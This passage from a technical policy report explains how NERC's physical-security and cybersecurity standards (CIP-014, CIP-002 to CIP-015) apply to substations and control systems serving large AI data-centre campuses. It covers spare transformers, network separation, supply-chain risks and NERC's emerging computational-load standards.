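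The draft extended the simulation to any transmission station within 1,500 feet (457 metres), whoever owned it, because one attack might damage both stations. The version that NERC's board adopted refers to nearby stations in the bulk electric system, NERC's term for the equipment that most of its standards cover. The campus's own substation probably falls outside that system, as explained earlier, so a utility could leave it out of the simulation even though it stands a few hundred metres away.

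A substation can pass the screen and still get no protection. Suppose the utility adds two 230 kV lines to the example substation, raising its score to 3,500. Engineers simulate its loss and find that 1 GW of demand disappears, frequency rises by about 0.03 Hz, and the rest of the grid stabilises. The substation is therefore not critical under CIP-014, and nobody has to evaluate the threats to it or write a security plan, even though its loss could leave the campus without grid power for months.

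NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2025) lets owners choose the criteria for deciding what counts as critical. A marked-up draft of the same document advises that criteria for lost demand should consider the whole interconnection (the connected grid that runs at one frequency) instead of local effects. If an owner set its limit at 3 GW of lost demand, the example substation would fall well below it and would not count as critical on that criterion.

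The result also depends on how the model represents neighbouring data centres. In an area like Northern Virginia, an attack on a substation could cause voltage dips like those that made data centres disconnect in July 2026, and the total loss of demand could be several times what the substation itself supplies. A model that represents data centres as steady demand would not capture this. In April, NERC's board noted that losses of computational load since 2022 were "not predicted through the current planning studies". In a region with many data centres, a CIP-014 assessment's finding that a substation is not critical deserves little confidence if the model used can't reproduce the July event.

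### From a critical substation to a security plan

If the assessment does identify a critical station, the utility goes through five more steps. IESO reports that CIP-014-4 leaves them substantively unchanged.

1. **Outside verification.** An unaffiliated company with planning experience checks the risk assessment within 90 days. If it recommends adding or removing a station, the utility has 60 days to do so or to record its technical reasons for refusing.
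2. **Notice to the control centre's operator.** If another company runs the control centre that operates the station, the utility must notify it within seven days. That company then has to carry out the remaining steps for the control centre.
3. **Threat evaluation.** Each company considers the particular features of its site, past attacks on similar facilities, and warnings from the police, government agencies and the industry's information-sharing centre.
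4. **Security plan.** Within 120 days of the verification, each company writes a plan to deter, detect, delay, assess, communicate and respond to the threats it has identified. The plan must also contain police contacts, a timetable for the work and a way to take account of new threats.
5. **Outside review.** An unaffiliated reviewer with security expertise examines the evaluation and the plan within 90 days. The company then has 60 days to adopt any recommendations or explain why it won't.

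These deadlines allow 300 days between the risk assessment and the end of the outside review, or 420 if both outside parties recommend changes. The standard sets no deadline for construction, but the company must keep to the timetable in its own plan, which may run for years.

The standard also does not prescribe specific measures such as walls, cameras or guards. This lets a company fit its protection to the site and avoids giving attackers a standard design to study. The disadvantage is that auditors can easily tell when a document is missing but have less basis for judging whether the protection is weak. Auditors are paying more attention to the problem. *2026 CMEP IP Risk Element* (Mejia, 2026) lists physical security among the year's priorities for compliance monitoring and focuses on the threat evaluation and the security plan.

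Utilities must keep the results confidential, so a data-centre company may not know whether the substation it depends on is on the critical list. A contract could require the utility to brief the company confidentially on how it protects the substation, so that the company can decide how much backup to buy.

### Why the revision did not add minimum protection

FERC ordered NERC to review CIP-014 on 15 December 2022, twelve days after the Moore County attack. It asked whether the standard covered the right substations, whether the risk assessment was adequate, and whether every substation and primary control centre on the bulk power system needed a minimum level of protection.

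NERC found the screening criteria adequate but the assessments inconsistent. In some cases utilities had not supplied enough technical evidence for their decisions. NERC did not recommend a uniform minimum. RTO Insider's *CIP-014*, a digest of trade news, reports that panellists at a joint FERC-NERC conference opposed mandatory minimum rules for critical facilities, and that FERC rejected a separate call for new physical security standards.

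Even the narrower revision had trouble winning votes. It received 11.67% approval in the first ballot, which closed in July 2024, then 47.37% that November, 57.27% in July 2025, 79.21% in May 2026 and 80.05% in the final ballot that June. According to NERC, some companies that had never found a critical station objected to assessing their stations every 36 months and to paying outside verifiers more often. Such a company would carry out five assessments over 15 years instead of three.

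NERC filed the standard on 28 July 2026 and FERC approved it about six weeks later, so NERC's review, drafting and voting took up most of the 45 months between FERC's 2022 order and the approval. For the first version, NERC met FERC's 90-day deadline by shortening its comment and voting periods (FERC, 2014). FERC set no deadline for a new standard in 2022 because it had ordered only a study.

Cost is the best argument against a universal minimum, because customers would pay to protect thousands of high-voltage substations, most of which the grid could lose without much difficulty. The argument is much weaker against a rule limited to substations that supply at least 500 MW of computational load. PJM serves about 10 GW of large computational loads, so the rule could cover at most 20 substations there today, unless some campuses draw on more than one. At PJM's forecast maximum of 40 GW by 2030,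 it could cover 80. At an assumed $20 million per substation, protection would cost $400 million today and $1.6 billion then. Data-centre companies could reasonably pay this, since the rule would be for their benefit.

### What a stronger rule could require

Cameras and fences do not stop anyone by themselves. They give responders time to arrive, and they work against an intruder only if:

Time the barriers hold after the first alarm > time to check the alarm + time for responders to arrive

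Suppose a fence and locks hold for five minutes after a sensor raises an alarm. An operator in a distant control room takes two minutes to check the cameras, and the police arrive 25 minutes after that, which is 22 minutes too late. A better camera might save one minute, but the police would still be 21 minutes late. If the operator checks the alarm in one minute and guards next door arrive three minutes later, the same fence holds long enough.

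A rule should therefore specify what the whole security system must achieve. It could require the owner to detect a person approaching at night or in bad weather, confirm the alarm within a minute, and get trained responders to the site before the intruder gets through the barriers. The owner would have to show in unannounced tests that it can meet these times. Sensors covering the ground outside the fence give earlier warning than sensors on the fence.

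An attacker can shoot at equipment from outside the fence, so the equipment needs its own protection. Solid, bullet-resistant walls can hide and shield transformers. Fire-resistant walls between transformers help keep one fire from destroying the whole row. The data-centre company can also put much of its switchgear indoors, which is easier to do before construction than afterwards.

Radar, radio sensors and cameras can detect drones, but US law generally bars private companies from jamming them or shooting them down. Detection gives staff a chance to take shelter and call the police, and gives investigators evidence. Screens or roofs can stop some small drones. Ukraine has built concrete shelters around transformers as a wartime defence against larger drones, but an American commercial site would benefit more from spacing out its equipment and keeping spares elsewhere.

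Guards are the main running cost. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which costs about $526,000 at an assumed $60 an hour. Most utility substations have no staff on site, but large data centres usually have guards already. The utility could let the campus's guards respond to alarms at its substation next door, provided the two companies agree on access, training, liability and the use of force. The training should cover where the live equipment is, because guards who don't know could get hurt.

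The data-centre company can install the same protection at its own substation, although no general federal rule requires it to. It should do so together with the utility, because strong walls around its own transformers are of little use if an attack next door cuts off all three lines. The lines run for miles, so guards can't watch them. The practical protection is to keep them apart, inspect them and store replacement towers and conductors nearby.

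Published figures give only a rough idea of what physical protection costs. After the Metcalf attack, PG&E planned to spend about $100 million on substation security, and Dominion up to $500 million, but these totals covered many sites. PolicyRisk's *FERC Seeks Comments on Unchanged Grid Reliability Forms* (2026) gives FERC's estimate that CIP-014 paperwork costs $1.04 million a year across 511 companies, or about $2,033 each. This excludes the cost of walls, guards and equipment.

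For the owner of an AI campus, even expensive protection costs little compared with an outage. If the example campus's servers cost $30 billion and last five years, each idle day wastes about $16 million. A $20 million security project would pay for itself if it prevented a day and a quarter of lost work. Split ownership is therefore likely to be a bigger obstacle than cost. The company may have no right to build on the utility's land, and a developer that leases the buildings out may not bear the cost of idle servers.

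### Spare transformers and delivery times

High-voltage transformers are the hardest equipment to replace quickly. Manufacturers build most large ones to order, and a unit can weigh well over 100 tons. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks, or nearly two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. HSToday more recently gave a range of two to five years, which suggests that supply hasn't recovered.

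In 2012 the Department of Energy put the typical price of a large transformer at $2 million to $7.5 million, depending on size and voltage. Prices have risen sharply since 2019. Even at $10 million, a spare would cost less than one idle day at the example campus.

The campus's large transformers are in its own substation, so the data-centre company has to arrange the spares. Suppose it needs eight transformers of 125 MW each and installs ten. It can lose any two without reducing its computing, but losing five would leave it with 625 MW of the 1,000 MW it needs. The Metcalf attack damaged 17 transformers at one site, so extra units in the same yard offer little protection against a determined group, and at least one spare should be kept at another site.

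A spare transformer must also match the site's voltages, electrical characteristics and dimensions, and the owner needs a crane, a heavy-transport company and a road or railway that can take the weight. In a 2012 trial, the Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved three specially designed 345 kV transformers from St Louis to Houston and had them working in less than a week. They had prepared the site and route in advance, so the trial is a poor guide to how quickly spares could be installed in an unplanned emergency.

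A company with several campuses can use the same transformer design at all of them and share spares between them. Utilities also share spares. Members of the industry's Spare Transformer Equipment Program must sell spares to another member when terrorists disable its substation, but only if the President declares an emergency. An attack that affected one data centre might never lead to a declaration. A requirement should therefore specify an enforceable right to a particular spare, because membership of a sharing scheme may not be enough.

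The utility's substation in the example mainly connects lines at the same voltage, so its owner should pay more attention to breakers, relays and the steel and insulators that support the conductors. High-voltage breakers have also been in short supply. Companies should order spares with the original equipment, because if they wait until the campus opens, it could be without them for its first two or three years.

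### Hardening one site or adding a second route

The campus can reduce its risk by making an attack less likely to succeed, by shortening repairs, or by taking power from a second substation. The table compares these options using the earlier example of a rare attack that cuts off the whole campus. The effects are illustrative assumptions. "Spares" covers whatever equipment the damaged substation needs.

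| Choice | Assumed effect | Expected loss, in megawatt-hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | One success in 200 years; 60-day repair | 7,200 |
| Harden the substation | Three-quarters of those attacks fail | 1,800 |
| Keep spares | Repair takes 14 days | 1,680 |
| Harden and keep spares | Both effects | 420 |
| Add a second full-capacity route | Only one attack in ten cuts off both routes | 720 |

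On these assumptions, hardening and spares together do better than a second route. If hardening stopped only half of the attacks, the combination would leave an expected loss of 840 megawatt-hours, and the second route would be slightly better. Nobody has data precise enough to settle which is better. But the calculation shows that spares are about as valuable as a large improvement in security, and a company can buy them without predicting how an attacker will behave.

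The table leaves out that a second route also keeps the campus running during storms, equipment failures and maintenance, all of which are much more common than attacks. At an assumed $5 million a mile, 15 miles of line would cost $75 million, and a second substation might add $50 million. The total is about the cost of leaving the servers idle for eight days, but buying land and getting permits could take years.

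The second route must also be able to supply the whole campus. If it can supply only 500 MW, losing the main substation still stops half the work. The two routes need to run separately to different parts of the transmission network, without sharing a substation, row of towers or bridge. Berlin's outage in January 2026 followed a fire on a single cable bridge.

If a campus is already under construction, the company should harden the existing substations and order spares straight away, then build a second supply route if planners can find one that is really separate. A company still choosing a site should plan the second route first, since moving the campus to a place between two strong substations may cost less than building a long line later.

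### How plans fail and what a reviewer would notice

Many security failures happen in the response to an alarm. Sensors react to animals, weather and passing cars, and an operator who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may dismiss a real one. A reviewer should ask for the alarm logs as well as the list of sensors. If some alarms went unchecked for half an hour, new cameras won't fix the problem. An unannounced test, with the police informed beforehand, would show how long a response takes.

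Police who reach a substation quickly may still wait at the gate because they don't know which equipment is live. Texas RE, the regional body that audits utilities in Texas, advises companies to work with first responders on safety, response time and familiarity with the site. A reviewer can ask the local police when they last visited the substation, who would meet them and how they would get in at night.

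Some security plans include no measures against a threat that the company has identified. For example, the evaluation might describe drones while the plan includes only a higher fence. Texas RE recommends that companies match each protective measure to the threats and vulnerabilities it addresses. This makes gaps easy to spot, though a reviewer still has to judge whether each measure would work.

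Delays in carrying out a security plan leave a site exposed, even if the plan is good. In August 2014, more than a year after the shooting at PG&E's Metcalf substation, thieves broke in and stole equipment while the company was still improving security there. A reviewer should compare the plan's timetable with what has been installed, and ask what temporary protection is in place wherever work is late.

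The utility chooses and pays its outside reviewer, who may hesitate to criticise a client. Auditors should read the recommendations that the utility rejected and the reasons it gave. They should also be suspicious of a reviewer who has examined many sites and never recommended a change.

A reviewer should also check spare transformers and second power routes on site. The reviewer can ask for the spare transformer's latest test results, confirm that the transport company still has a suitable trailer, and trace both power routes on a map to confirm that they lead to different sources. If the owner can't produce the test results or the map, the reviewer should assess the site as if it had no spare and only one route.

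## Protecting the control systems that connect the data centre to the grid

An intruder who can send commands to the campus's control systems doesn't need to get past its walls and guards. Protecting these systems starts with listing them, because operators can't isolate, update or monitor a device they have forgotten about.

### An inventory of the example campus

The list should cover every grid-facing system and every connection to one. It should also show how much power each system could switch, so that the owner knows which to protect first.

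| System | What a wrong command could do | Largest change in demand | Usual outside connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility's relays and gateway | Open the breakers on the incoming lines | 1,000 MW | Utility's control room |
| Customer's relays and power-management system | Disconnect transformers or the whole site | 1,000 MW | Relay engineers; sometimes the utility |
| Load-management software and job scheduler | Start, stop or move computing | 1,000 MW | The company's cloud network |
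| UPS and battery controllers | Switch a building to its batteries | 100 MW per building | Manufacturer's monitoring service |
| Generator controllers and transfer switches | Disconnect a building, or stop its backup supply | 100 MW per building | Service contractor |
| Building and cooling controls | Stop the cooling, so that servers slow down or shut off within minutes | 100 MW per building | Controls contractor |
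| Link to the utility and PJM | Deliver false readings or instructions | Up to 1,000 MW if the site obeys automatically | Telecommunications company |

Vendor connections need their own entries, because a contractor who services all ten buildings may be able to reach 1,000 MW of equipment from one laptop. For each device, the owner should record the software version, who may change the settings, what it communicates with and when the manufacturer will stop supporting it. The owner also needs to know what the device does when it loses its network connection, because a UPS controller that keeps its last settings is much safer than one that switches to batteries.

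Construction drawings do not reliably show what contractors installed. *Navigating U.S. Standards and Regulation for Digital Energy Systems* (2026), a report by the federal Idaho National Laboratory, identifies undocumented connections as a common weakness where companies add equipment gradually through trials and vendor-run platforms. The owner should therefore check the list of connected equipment against network traffic and against what is found on a walk through the buildings.

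### Which systems the CIP standards cover

Utilities make a similar list under CIP-002, which determines how strictly the other CIP standards apply to each system. The list includes a computer only if its failure or misuse would harm the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes. A computer that meets this test must be listed even if it has a backup, since an intruder might compromise both.

CIP-002 then sorts the systems into three levels. The main criteria appear in NERC's *CIP-002-8* (2024), a draft of the version that FERC (2026) approved in March:

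- **High impact:** control centres that oversee large parts of the grid, such as PJM's, or that operate the most important substations.
- **Medium impact:** systems at power plants of 1,500 MW or more, at substations of 500 kV or more, and at smaller substations that score more than 3,000 points on the scale also used for CIP-014.
- **Low impact:** all other systems that the standard covers.

The utility substation that supplies the example campus falls short of that score, so its relays are low impact. Two more 230 kV lines would make them medium impact. CIP-002 does not require a simulation of the substation's loss, so the relays would then need stricter cyber protection even if CIP-014 did not require a physical security plan for the site.

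The campus's systems usually have no impact rating, because CIP-002 applies to grid operators, utilities and generator companies, not to their customers. A utility system that can automatically disconnect 300 MW or more of customer demand to protect the grid is rated medium impact, but no CIP standard covers the campus's load-management software, which can remove 1,000 MW. In an emergency the grid relies on the utility's system, not the campus's software, but misuse of either could suddenly remove hundreds of megawatts of demand.

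Building a power plant on the site wouldn't change the cybersecurity requirements much. If the owner of a 1,000 MW gas-fired plant had to register with NERC, the plant's controls would normally be classed as low impact. NERC has also begun to register solar and battery plants as small as 20 MW, but INL reports that the smaller ones have no CIP duties yet.

### What NERC found outside the stricter rules

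In December 2024, NERC's board told its staff to examine whether the CIP standards still gave enough basic protection. The resulting Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap (NERC, 2026) concluded that most of the operational technology used to run the grid is now outside the medium- and high-impact categories. The share in those categories is shrinking as smaller plants connect and outside companies operate more equipment remotely.

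The Roadmap gives no percentage, and a statement quoted by the American Public Power Association refers more cautiously to "a growing portion" of this technology. INL cites a 2014 estimate that the federal standards cover only 10% to 20% of physical grid assets, but that figure includes local distribution equipment and doesn't count computers. There is good evidence that the gap is widening, but its size is uncertain.

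NERC also found that the CIP standards' minimum requirements do not cover large customers. Even so, it ranked the manipulation of large loads 19th of 22 security risks, with supply-chain attacks first. The low rank mostly reflects a likelihood score of 2.5 out of 5. The impact score, 3.67, was the same as for drone attacks on grid equipment, and existing protection was weaker for only three other risks.

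The ranking is a rough guide at best. NERC advises readers to treat the scores as broad categories, and it took account of an industry survey with only 88 responses. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a presentation by a NERC manager, reports that 43 of those responses showed fatigue with the number of risks. For large loads, NERC recommended continued monitoring and no new security standard. A data-centre company therefore has to choose its own controls. The security chapter of NERC's voluntary guideline of May 2026 is a reasonable starting point, because it follows the subjects of the CIP standards.

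### Separating networks and controlling access

The first control to install is a barrier between networks, so that someone who breaks into an office computer can't reach the breakers from it. A firewall should block every connection that the owner hasn't approved. If an outside system only needs readings, a one-way gateway can send them out without letting commands in.

CIP-005 requires utilities to put their networked high- and medium-impact systems behind a defined electronic perimeter and to justify each connection they allow through it. For low-impact systems, utilities must limit traffic to what is necessary. Michael Ravnitzky objected to the new low-impact standard and asked FERC to require network separation or an equivalent control for these systems too, but FERC declined. NERC's guideline recommends robust separation between a data centre's office network and its operational technology.

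Separating business networks from control networks is not enough on an AI campus, because the job scheduler is both business software and a grid-facing system. The scheduler needs its own protected network, and the power equipment should accept only a few kinds of command from it. The owner should also separate the ten buildings' control systems from one another, so that an intruder in one building's UPS controllers could remove only 100 MW of load instead of 1,000 MW. This works only if the buildings don't share an administrator password or a management server.

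Engineers and vendors need remote access to the control systems, and intruders will try to use it too. CIP-005 requires multi-factor authentication for remote users of high-impact systems and of medium-impact systems that can be reached from outside over a network. These users must provide something besides a password, such as a physical security key, so a stolen password isn't enough. They must also go through an intermediate computer, which keeps their own laptops from connecting directly to the controls.

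The rules for low-impact systems are weaker. CIP-003-11, the new low-impact standard, will require utilities to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic, but it only suggests multi-factor authentication. The Roadmap recommends closing this gap, and Buchanan reports that a team began work in May. But CIP-003-11 took 41 months to go from recommendation to approval, and Power Magazine's *FERC Acts on Four Reliability Standards* reports that utilities have another 36 to prepare. On the same timetable, a rule recommended in January 2026 would not become binding until June 2032.

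The guideline recommends strict controls on remote access to any data-centre system that could affect the grid, but it leaves the method to the company. The campus should require two-factor authentication for everyone who connects remotely, including vendors. A vendor's access should stay closed until staff open it for a particular job, and the system should record the session. Some old controllers don't support two-factor authentication, so their owner should route remote connections through an intermediate computer that does.

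The campus also exchanges readings and instructions with the utility and PJM, often over a telecommunications company's lines. Encryption stops an intruder on those lines from reading the messages, and authentication stops the intruder from forging them. Authentication matters more here because a false order to cut demand would do more harm than a stolen meter reading. Many common industrial protocols have neither built in. After Chinese state-linked hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into telecommunications companies, NERC advised utilities to treat every outside circuit as untrusted.

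The CIP-012 standard protects only the links between control centres. Its latest version took effect on 1 July 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), and adds a requirement to prepare for the loss of those links. The standard does not cover the link from the utility's substation to its control room, or the campus's own link. In June, NERC began studying whether to extend protection to links of this kind.

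The guideline recommends encrypted and authenticated protocols for all data exchanged with a large load, which goes further than the binding rule for utilities. Encryption adds a small delay, which doesn't matter for readings collected every few seconds but could matter for signals between relays that must act within hundredths of a second. Engineers should therefore test those links separately.

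### Noticing intruders and controlling changes

Barriers and passwords do little against an intruder who already has a valid account. Operators can look for such an intruder by recording who logs in and what they change, and by monitoring the internal network for unusual traffic between devices. Volt Typhoon stayed inside one municipal utility for more than 300 days, and INL reports that the utility learned of it only when the FBI called.

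CIP-007 requires utilities to keep logs of logins and malicious software on their more important systems. CIP-015-1 will add monitoring inside the electronic perimeter. It took effect in September 2025, but Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026* gives 1 October 2028 as the first compliance deadline. The standard doesn't apply to low-impact systems. NERC's guideline says a data centre's network should be able to detect incidents, but it gives no specific advice on logs or internal monitoring.

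Monitoring works badly without a good inventory. Suppose the software examines a million connections a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000. It produces 100 false alarms a day, which take 25 hours to check at 15 minutes each. If the owner knows which devices normally communicate and can cut the error rate to one in 100,000, the checking takes two and a half hours. Normal communication is easier to identify on a control network than in an office, because controllers repeat the same exchanges all day.

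The campus should send copies of its logs to a separate computer that the operators of the control systems can't alter. The clocks that timestamp the logs should match those of the electrical recorders, so that an investigator can link a sudden fall in demand to the command that caused it.

Patching removes known flaws before an intruder can use them. For high- and medium-impact systems, CIP-007 gives a utility 35 days to assess a new security patch and another 35 to install it or write a plan to reduce the risk by other means. NERC found that the requirements for low-impact systems do not cover patching or several other basic controls, even under CIP-003-11. For data centres, the guideline recommends regular vulnerability assessments, penetration tests and coordination of updates.

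A faulty patch can do as much damage as an intruder. If the campus updated all its UPS controllers overnight and the new software misread the voltage, ten buildings could disconnect from the grid at the same time. The owner should test each update on a spare controller, install it in one building, and wait before updating the others. Firewalls and remote-access equipment should be patched first because they face the internet. Intruders exploited firewall flaws in both of the American cases that INL describes, and both sites were too small to be covered by the CIP cyber rules.

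Change control protects settings from intruders and from mistakes. Lowering the number of voltage dips that a UPS tolerates could make a repeat of the July 2026 event more likely. CIP-010 requires utilities to record the approved configuration of their more important systems and authorise changes to it. For high-impact systems, they must also check for unauthorised changes at least once every 35 days.

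NERC's guideline recommends reviewing security annually and formally amending the interconnection agreement when the security arrangements change. The campus can check controller settings more often, because software can compare every controller's settings with the approved copy each night. Two people should approve any change to relay settings, UPS thresholds or limits in the load-management software.

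Virtualisation lets one physical computer run several virtual computers, each with its own software. Configuration rules written for physical computers fit virtual ones poorly. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved changes to 11 CIP standards so that utilities can use virtualisation securely, though they don't have to use it. Staff can isolate or rebuild a virtual computer quickly after an attack, but an intruder who controls the physical machine may control everything on it. The campus should therefore keep its load-management software and the backup copy on separate physical machines, and run customers' jobs on other machines.

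### Recovering and responding

Recovery plans limit the damage when the other controls fail. CIP-009 requires utilities to write and test these plans for high- and medium-impact systems, and the guideline recommends robust backups and restoration for any data-centre system that affects the grid. At least one copy of the settings should be offline, where ransomware can't reach it. The campus also needs spare controllers because intruders can ruin hardware, as they did in Poland.

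Restoration can take longer than managers expect. If all 400 generator controllers needed reloading and each took two hours, ten technicians would have to work 80 hours each. With prepared files and a practised 15-minute procedure, they would have to work 10 hours each. An owner can test which figure is realistic by timing the work on a few spare controllers.

Under CIP-008, a utility must report a serious incident on its high- or medium-impact systems within an hour of identifying it. Utilities also need response plans for low-impact systems. For large loads, the guideline recommends that the interconnection agreement include a response plan that the utility and the data centre have written and tested together. It also suggests that data-centre staff take part in GridEx, a large exercise held every two years that simulates attacks on the grid.

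Unlike ordinary company plans, the joint plan should account for how disconnecting an infected system could affect the grid. A security team's instinct is to disconnect the system immediately, but shutting down the campus's power controls could suddenly remove a gigawatt of demand from the grid. The plan should let staff cut the network connection while holding demand steady and, if necessary, then reduce demand at a rate agreed with PJM. It should also name who can make that decision at night.

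### When the new rules take effect

| Rule | Main change for utilities | Compliance date |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-012-2 | Keep links between control centres available as well as secure | 1 July 2026 |
| Revised supply-chain standards | Stronger checks on suppliers and wider coverage | None yet; NERC's revisions are due around spring 2027 |
| Virtualisation standards | Rules that fit virtual computers | Around mid-2028, with earlier adoption allowed |
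| CIP-015-1 | Monitoring inside high- and medium-impact networks | In phases from 1 October 2028 |
| CIP-003-11 | Authentication and detection for low-impact systems | Around mid-2029 |

A campus that opens in mid-2027 could depend for two years on utility relays that don't yet have to meet CIP-003-11. Cost is a weak reason for the utility to wait, since FERC estimates that a small utility will spend about $34,000 to comply, much less than the campus would lose if its servers sat idle for an hour.

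### Suppliers and foreign-made equipment

An attacker who compromises a supplier can get past most of these controls, because customers trust the supplier's equipment and updates. CIP-013 requires utilities to have a plan for managing this risk when they buy high- and medium-impact systems. NERC's guideline recommends that data-centre companies investigate the security of vendors that provide control systems, network devices and critical software.

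In September 2025, FERC gave NERC 18 months to strengthen the supply-chain standards and extend them to other devices inside the electronic perimeter. FERC had proposed requiring utilities to check the accuracy of what vendors tell them, but Power Magazine reports that FERC dropped this requirement after the industry objected. A utility may still be able to accept a vendor's completed questionnaire without testing any of the answers.

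Much of the public concern is about equipment from China. Reports about this equipment often don't distinguish between ordinary security flaws, remote access that the manufacturer openly provides, and hidden devices installed for sabotage.

Inverters have well-documented security flaws, which matter to a data centre because its UPS and batteries use similar electronics. INL cites inverters certified to industry standards that failed nine of ten laboratory cybersecurity tests. It also cites Forescout's discovery of 46 serious flaws in products from three leading solar inverter makers, and vendors' use of one simple default password across whole product lines. These flaws reflect careless design rather than sabotage, and equipment made in the United States can have them too.

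Some manufacturers also have remote access to the equipment they sell. Reuters reported in May 2025 that someone in China had remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers. The episode suggests that a supplier, or anyone who takes over its systems, could disable many customers' equipment at once, but it is not evidence of a government plan to do so.

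The evidence for hidden devices is weaker. The same Reuters report cited two unnamed people who said that experts had found undocumented communication equipment in some Chinese inverters, and one of them said the same of some batteries. A US highway agency's advisory later that year also described undocumented cellular radios in foreign-made inverters and battery systems. Neither account showed that anyone had used the equipment to cause harm, and a manufacturer might install it for maintenance without documenting it. NERC's Roadmap describes a hypothetical scenario, written for its survey, in which hidden hardware in replacement relays causes cascading outages.

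The public case that transformers contain hidden devices rests mostly on suspicion. In 2019, federal officials diverted a large Chinese-made transformer to Sandia National Laboratories for examination, but they have not published any finding of a hidden device. The parts of a transformer to inspect and isolate are its electronic monitors, cooling controls and voltage-adjusting equipment, because these can receive commands, unlike the core and coils.

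The campus can defend against all three problems without deciding which government to trust. It can block controllers from contacting the manufacturer, require equipment to work without an outside connection, and have an independent laboratory open and test samples. Sampling is good at finding a device that the manufacturer put in every unit, but it often misses tampering that affects only a few units. If one unit in 100 in a large shipment contained a hidden radio, inspecting 50 units would find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Inspecting 300 would raise the probability to about 95%.

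A complete ban on foreign-made equipment could also leave a damaged substation out of service for longer, because it would exclude some transformer suppliers. A ban makes more sense for control electronics with remote access that the owner can't remove.

### Whether CIP rewards paperwork

Critics of the CIP standards argue that utilities spend too much effort proving compliance and too little on security. FERC's figures partly support this. A small utility will spend roughly $34,000 on CIP-003-11, of which nearly $15,000, or 44%, will go on documentation. INL warns that a certificate shows only that equipment met a requirement on a particular day. Later updates, new connections and installation mistakes can make the equipment unsafe while it remains certified.

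The argument for the paperwork is that an auditor can't enforce a rule without evidence, and that some of the documents are useful anyway. Monitoring and patching, for example, both depend on an accurate inventory. FERC also describes the CIP standards as results-based, meaning that a utility can choose the method that suits its equipment. The American intrusions that INL describes happened at sites outside the CIP cyber rules. Two cases can't prove that the rules would have stopped the intrusions, but they suggest that letting companies choose their own precautions is no safer.

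The criticism is therefore a better argument for changing how auditors check compliance than for dropping the rules. FERC took this approach in its virtualisation order. NERC had proposed letting utilities exempt themselves from certain requirements their equipment couldn't meet, and choose their own alternative protection, without having to report this. FERC approved the wording but ordered NERC to set clear criteria, make utilities report each use of the exception, and send FERC anonymised totals every year.

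An assessor can use simple tests to tell whether the documents match what happens at the site:

| Record | Sign of paper compliance | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every entry has the same review date | Choose ten devices in the building and look for them in the list |
| Firewall rules | The same vague reason appears beside each one | Ask an engineer what would stop working without a particular rule |
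| Exceptions | "Not capable" with no replacement date | Check the manufacturer's manual |
| Patch plans | Staff have extended the same deadline several times | Ask what protects the device in the meantime |
| Security alerts | None at all, or staff close each one within seconds | Trigger a harmless alert without warning |
| Backups | Many successful copies but no record of a restoration | Watch staff restore a spare controller |
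| Vendor questionnaires | Perfect answers without evidence | Ask for an independent test of the installed version |
| Incident plan | It names people who have left | Ring the emergency number at night |

The assessor should choose the devices and the time of the test, because a company that knows them in advance can prepare ten devices and leave thousands unchecked. Tests on live power equipment need the operators' agreement. Testing a spare controller or a single building at low load is usually enough.

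## Limiting how suddenly the data centre's demand can change

An electrical limit on sudden changes in demand can reduce the harm when an intruder gets past the passwords and firewalls. An intruder who took over the example campus's job scheduler could order every server to stop. If the only limit were a setting in the scheduler, the intruder could delete it first. A large battery with its own controller, which does not accept commands from the scheduler, would start charging as the servers stopped, so demand on the grid would fall over several minutes instead of all at once.

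Engineers call this a hardware limit, though nearly all such equipment also runs some software. The device must work independently. It should measure voltage and current itself, act without a network connection, and accept new settings only from someone at the device with a key. A UPS does not meet this requirement if its manufacturer can change its voltage thresholds remotely.

Some limits are easy to build this way. A timer on each building's main breaker can stop all ten buildings from reconnecting at the same time, whatever commands the software sends. Preventing a sudden fall in demand is harder, because no relay can make an idle server use electricity, and a relay that disconnected the campus to enforce the limit would itself cause a sudden fall.

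Electrical limits also help when an accident or an attack on a transmission line causes a voltage dip at data centres many miles away. If the sites stay connected, the grid doesn't lose their demand as well as the line.

### From an alert to a proposed standard

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, the most serious of its three kinds. Replies to an earlier alert had shown that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computational loads. The new alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven "essential actions":

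1. Grid planners specify the data they need from each site to model it, including UPS settings and the fastest expected rise and fall in demand.
2. Planners study how much more demand each area can take, and which faults could make many data centres drop off together.
3. Planners widen their definition of the changes that trigger a new study. It should cover growth, new settings and new uses, such as turning a cryptocurrency mine into an AI training site.
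4. Transmission owners set up a process for testing sites before they enter service.
5. Planners and transmission owners correct grid problems that could cut off computational loads during routine faults, and work with customers on ride-through.
6. Transmission owners install fault recorders.
7. Control rooms set up direct communication and joint operating procedures with the sites.

The alert went to grid companies, not data-centre companies. Recipients had to acknowledge it within a week and report their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for ignoring the alert's seven actions. None of those actions concerns security.

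On 16 July, FERC ordered NERC under section 215 to file its first standards by the end of the year. NERC already planned to file by then, but FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". FERC also told NERC to write the registration rules that would bring data-centre companies under the standards. It let NERC work in phases, with the work plan for the second phase due on 1 March 2027.

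NERC changed its proposed criteria for who should register during the year. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* describes the April version, which had a single category for sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kV, with more than 1 MW of computing equipment. The May alert repeats those figures, which are now out of date. In August, NERC (2026) proposed replacing the single category with two, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator, and raising the threshold to 50 MW at 100 kV or above. Walton reports the same figures for the version that passed the final ballot in October.

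The higher threshold still covers most of the demand. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a presentation by an engineer at the utility CenterPoint Energy, uses NERC's estimate that data centres will draw about 79.5 GW by the end of 2027. A 50 MW threshold covers 86% of that, and a 75 MW threshold would cover 80%. The 14% left out by the 50 MW threshold is about 11 GW, nearly three times the demand lost in Virginia in July 2026, but it is spread over many places and would be unlikely to be lost all at once.

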